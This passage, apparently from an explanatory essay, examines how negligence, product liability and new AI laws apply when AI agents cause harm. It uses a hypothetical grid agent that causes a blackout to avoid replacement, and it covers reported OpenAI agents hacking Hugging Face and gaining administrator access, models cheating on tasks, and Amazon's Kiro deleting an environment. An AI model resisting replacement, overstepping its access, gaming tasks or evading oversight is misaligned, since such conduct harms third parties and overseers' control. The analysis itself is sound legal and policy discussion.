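Suppose one family's pipes freeze and burst during the staged blackout, causing $40,000 of damage. The family sues the power company and the developer that rents the model to the company.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. The family would have to show that a defendant owed them such care, fell short of it and so caused the damage. US judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

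B < P × L

The test compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the chance of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If a second engineer's approval costs $200,000 a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a $300 million blackout, it prevents an average of $3 million in losses a year, and the power company was careless to do without it. Courts rarely have such figures, but they weigh the same factors without numbers.

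In a negligence case, the agent's motive matters mainly because it bears on what people should have foreseen. If the engineers had traced the earlier false fault reports to the agent, they had reason to expect more trouble. The case against the developer would depend on whether its tests had shown the model resisting replacement and whether it had warned its customer.

Under strict product liability, a company that makes or sells a defective product generally has to pay for the injuries and property damage the defect causes, however careful the company was. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A model inclined to black out a city to avoid replacement would be a good candidate for a defective design. The claim would be weaker in the version with the mislabelled simulator,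 where the model did what the company asked based on the information the model had.

| Fact about the blackout | In a negligence claim | In a strict product liability claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was trying to stay in service | Matters if a defendant should have expected it | Central, as a possible design defect |
| The developer tested the model carefully | A strong defence for the developer | Not a defence |
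| The power company required no second approval | Central to the case against the power company | May shift part of the cost from the developer to the power company |
| A safer model was feasible | Evidence of carelessness if the developer knew about it | Often decisive in judging the design |
| The defendant added safeguards afterwards | Generally not allowed as proof of carelessness | California courts have allowed it as evidence of a defect |

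An agent's disposition matters more under strict liability than under negligence, which depends more on what people did about that disposition. But strict product liability applies only to products, and US courts haven't settled whether an AI model is one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

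A jury can also divide the fault. If it assigned 70% to the power company and 30% to the developer, their shares of the $40,000 would be $28,000 and $12,000. Lewontin's objection to dividing up joint causes doesn't rule this out, because the jury compares how far each company fell short of its duties, not how much of the blackout each one produced.

### The excuse that California removed

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused" the harm alleged by the person suing. The bill added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

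The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new liability, so the family would still have to prove its case. They would usually rely on the older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, as summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

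An agent's autonomy can therefore still be used as evidence. Under AB 316, a developer can't escape liability merely because the agent chose to attack, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. It can also still blame its customer's deployment settings.

One early test is a suit against OpenAI by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit. LASST filed the suit on September 29 and cites AB 316, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". CNBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

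AB 316 leaves at least two difficulties with the suit unresolved. It covers harm to the plaintiff, but Hugging Face isn't a party to the case. LASST relies on having had to divert its own staff and money to deal with the hack, and a court may not accept that the agents caused this.

LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, whose main offences require someone to access a computer knowingly and without permission. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. But OpenAI says it learned only days later that they were inside Hugging Face's servers. The law's distinction between knowledge and recklessness could therefore matter. The relevant state of mind would be OpenAI's, regardless of what the agents had written in their reasoning.

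### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

Amazon's account of an outage in December 2025 shows how a company can attribute a failure to the operator. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let its coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The newspaper said the outage lasted 13 hours.

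In a public statement, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was extremely limited and affected one service, a tool that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo reports that Amazon told the Financial Times this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

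A senior Amazon employee gave the newspaper a different account, which The Stack quotes. The employee described two outages in which engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the second event never affected AWS.

The two explanations of the December outage could both be true. The role had too much access, and Kiro may have deleted something it should have left alone. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did or why. To judge how much the agent mattered, an outsider would need to know whether an engineer with the same access and the same problem would have deleted the environment. If most engineers would have made a smaller repair, the agent's judgment helps explain the outage, even though the outage couldn't have happened without the access.

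Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. This is sensible whichever explanation is right, since a reviewer can stop a bad change from a person or an agent. It also suggests that the fault lay partly in how the company granted access, not just with the user who set up the role. Amazon similarly acknowledged that, in a later incident on its shopping site, its systems had allowed a user's error to have a wider effect than it should have.

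Amazon was both developer and deployer here, so the explanation moved blame from its product to its own staff. The same explanation would matter more if a customer had suffered the outage. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure what it can do. A customer who had switched off those requests would be partly at fault in a negligence case. But if a developer can predict that busy engineers will switch them off, a court could still find the product defective because it allowed an agent to delete a live system without any further check.

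### Whether talk of rogue agents protects companies

Nguyen and colleagues argued in November 2026 that words like "rogue" and "misaligned" help a company build its defence. If investigators begin by asking why the agents behaved as they did, the intrusion into Hugging Face looks like a new scientific puzzle. The company can then say it could not have anticipated the intrusion, and liability seems unusually hard to assign. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with the decisions of the people who developed and deployed the system. A court does not need a theory of what the agents wanted to judge whether OpenAI was careless to restart its tests.

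They also quote OpenAI researchers who told a security conference that attackers would soon deploy "agent collectives". But the researchers said this while presenting a reconstruction of the Hugging Face incident, so it is little evidence of what OpenAI expected before the incident. The company's earlier alerts are much better evidence of that.

One objection is that a hazard remains even if every manager can be held to account. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (July 2026) treats the intrusion as a clear case of misalignment. It cites METR's finding that frontier models cheated in at least one in six of their successes on METR's hardest tasks. If a regulator inspected only OpenAI's sandbox, the models would still tend to cheat when used by customers who have no way to detect it.

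Evidence about how agents behave can also strengthen the case against a company. The common law has long held people liable for harm by an animal they knew to be dangerous, so the owner of a dog with a record of biting can't escape liability by calling it vicious. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the state's complaint. An investigator who ignored the agents' behaviour would miss some of the best evidence that a later incident was foreseeable. Nguyen and colleagues are right that a company shouldn't be able to use its agents' dispositions as an excuse, but that is a reason to ask what the company knew about those dispositions.

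Alabama's inquiry suggests that talk of "rogue AI" needn't mislead investigators. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) warned of "rogue AI" when it announced the inquiry, but it also blamed OpenAI's lack of oversight and safeguards. Most of the 16 requests in its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) concern the company, and cover the safety measures in place during the tests, the policies behind them, the losses people suffered and any similar incidents. Others concern the agents, including notes that one apparently left for future versions of itself.

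Alabama also wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern about testing. These people could explain what managers knew, but the request might discourage others from speaking up. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* contrasts this request with an earlier letter in which 15 states, including Alabama, asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while Nguyen and colleagues say they had raised alarms about its internal processes.

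### Duties on models and duties on deployment

Lawsuits mostly come after harm has occurred, but several recent laws require companies to act beforehand. These laws differ in whether a company's duties depend on the model or on how it is used.

| Law | Duties that attach to the model | Duties that attach to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure | Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
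| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them and report critical safety incidents | None for customers, though a developer's framework must cover its own internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must publish their safety approach and report safety incidents within 72 hours | None for customers |

The EU act is the only one of the three that would put duties on the power company. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, which could well cover an agent that operates breakers. Deployers' duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

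Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the model rules. The code requires them to assess systemic risks, including loss of control. As sources of risk, it lists a model's capabilities, its propensities (including misalignment with human intent) and its affordances, such as access to tools. A developer that follows the code therefore has to consider both sides of the dispute, although it will know much less about the permissions its customers give the model than about the model itself.

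SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027.

The main weakness of the state laws is their narrow definition of an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether false records meant for an imagined scorer would qualify. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien conclude in *The OpenAI/Hugging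 Face Incident* that the intrusion probably fell below the reporting thresholds of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. They add that even when a company has to report, these laws require little more than a summary.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many rules apply only once a developer releases a model, so they may not cover one like the research model behind the attack. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new model available to others, but not when the model stays inside the company. The EU act's preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into another company's servers might fall outside this exemption, but by then it would be too late to prevent the break-in.

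SB 53 partly closes the gap. It requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight, and it requires the developer to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries describe the dangers a company expects, and OpenAI's staff didn't recognise what the message board meant when they saw it.

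No federal law requires companies to report on internal models or incidents involving them. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before their planned release. CNAS wants the government to extend it to internal use, and so do Covino and colleagues, who also propose a common risk report on a model's "means, motives, and opportunities" to cause harm. That report would require evidence about the model's dispositions as well as its access. They also want standard rules on what companies must report, to whom and how quickly. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require companies to disclose significant incidents.

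OpenAI and other developers have since accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes more internal oversight and independent audits. Duball reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Until they do, outsiders will have trouble judging whether a company has broken them.

Liability law partly fills the gap, because a company can be negligent toward outsiders whether or not it has released a model. Strict product liability fits poorly, since a developer that never supplied the model to anyone hasn't put a product on the market. Negligence law, which requires proof of carelessness, may therefore govern the most capable models in their first months, when almost all the evidence is inside the company.

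### The inquiries into OpenAI

Investigators have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which wasn't written for agents. The 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, telling it to preserve its records and alleging possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy statutes (MLex, 2026). They also asked it to stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show it controlled them. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

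In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Delaware's Department of Justice then subpoenaed OpenAI, as Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Delaware also influences how OpenAI is run. When it approved the company's restructuring in 2025, one condition was that the chair of the safety committee not sit on the for-profit company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

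California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or comfort. The lawsuit alleges that the agents' attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable and that OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to contain them. The state also describes earlier incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

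The case is mainly about deployment, but the agents' record supports the claim that OpenAI should have expected trouble. The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends on the company's statements, so California could win it without showing why the agents attacked.

California is seeking a court order, the return of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, a negligible sum for the company, while one violation for each of a million misled users would cost it $2.5 billion.

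OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support the claim that other labs face it too, but a common practice can still be careless. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and the court didn't excuse the owners just because most other tugs lacked them too.
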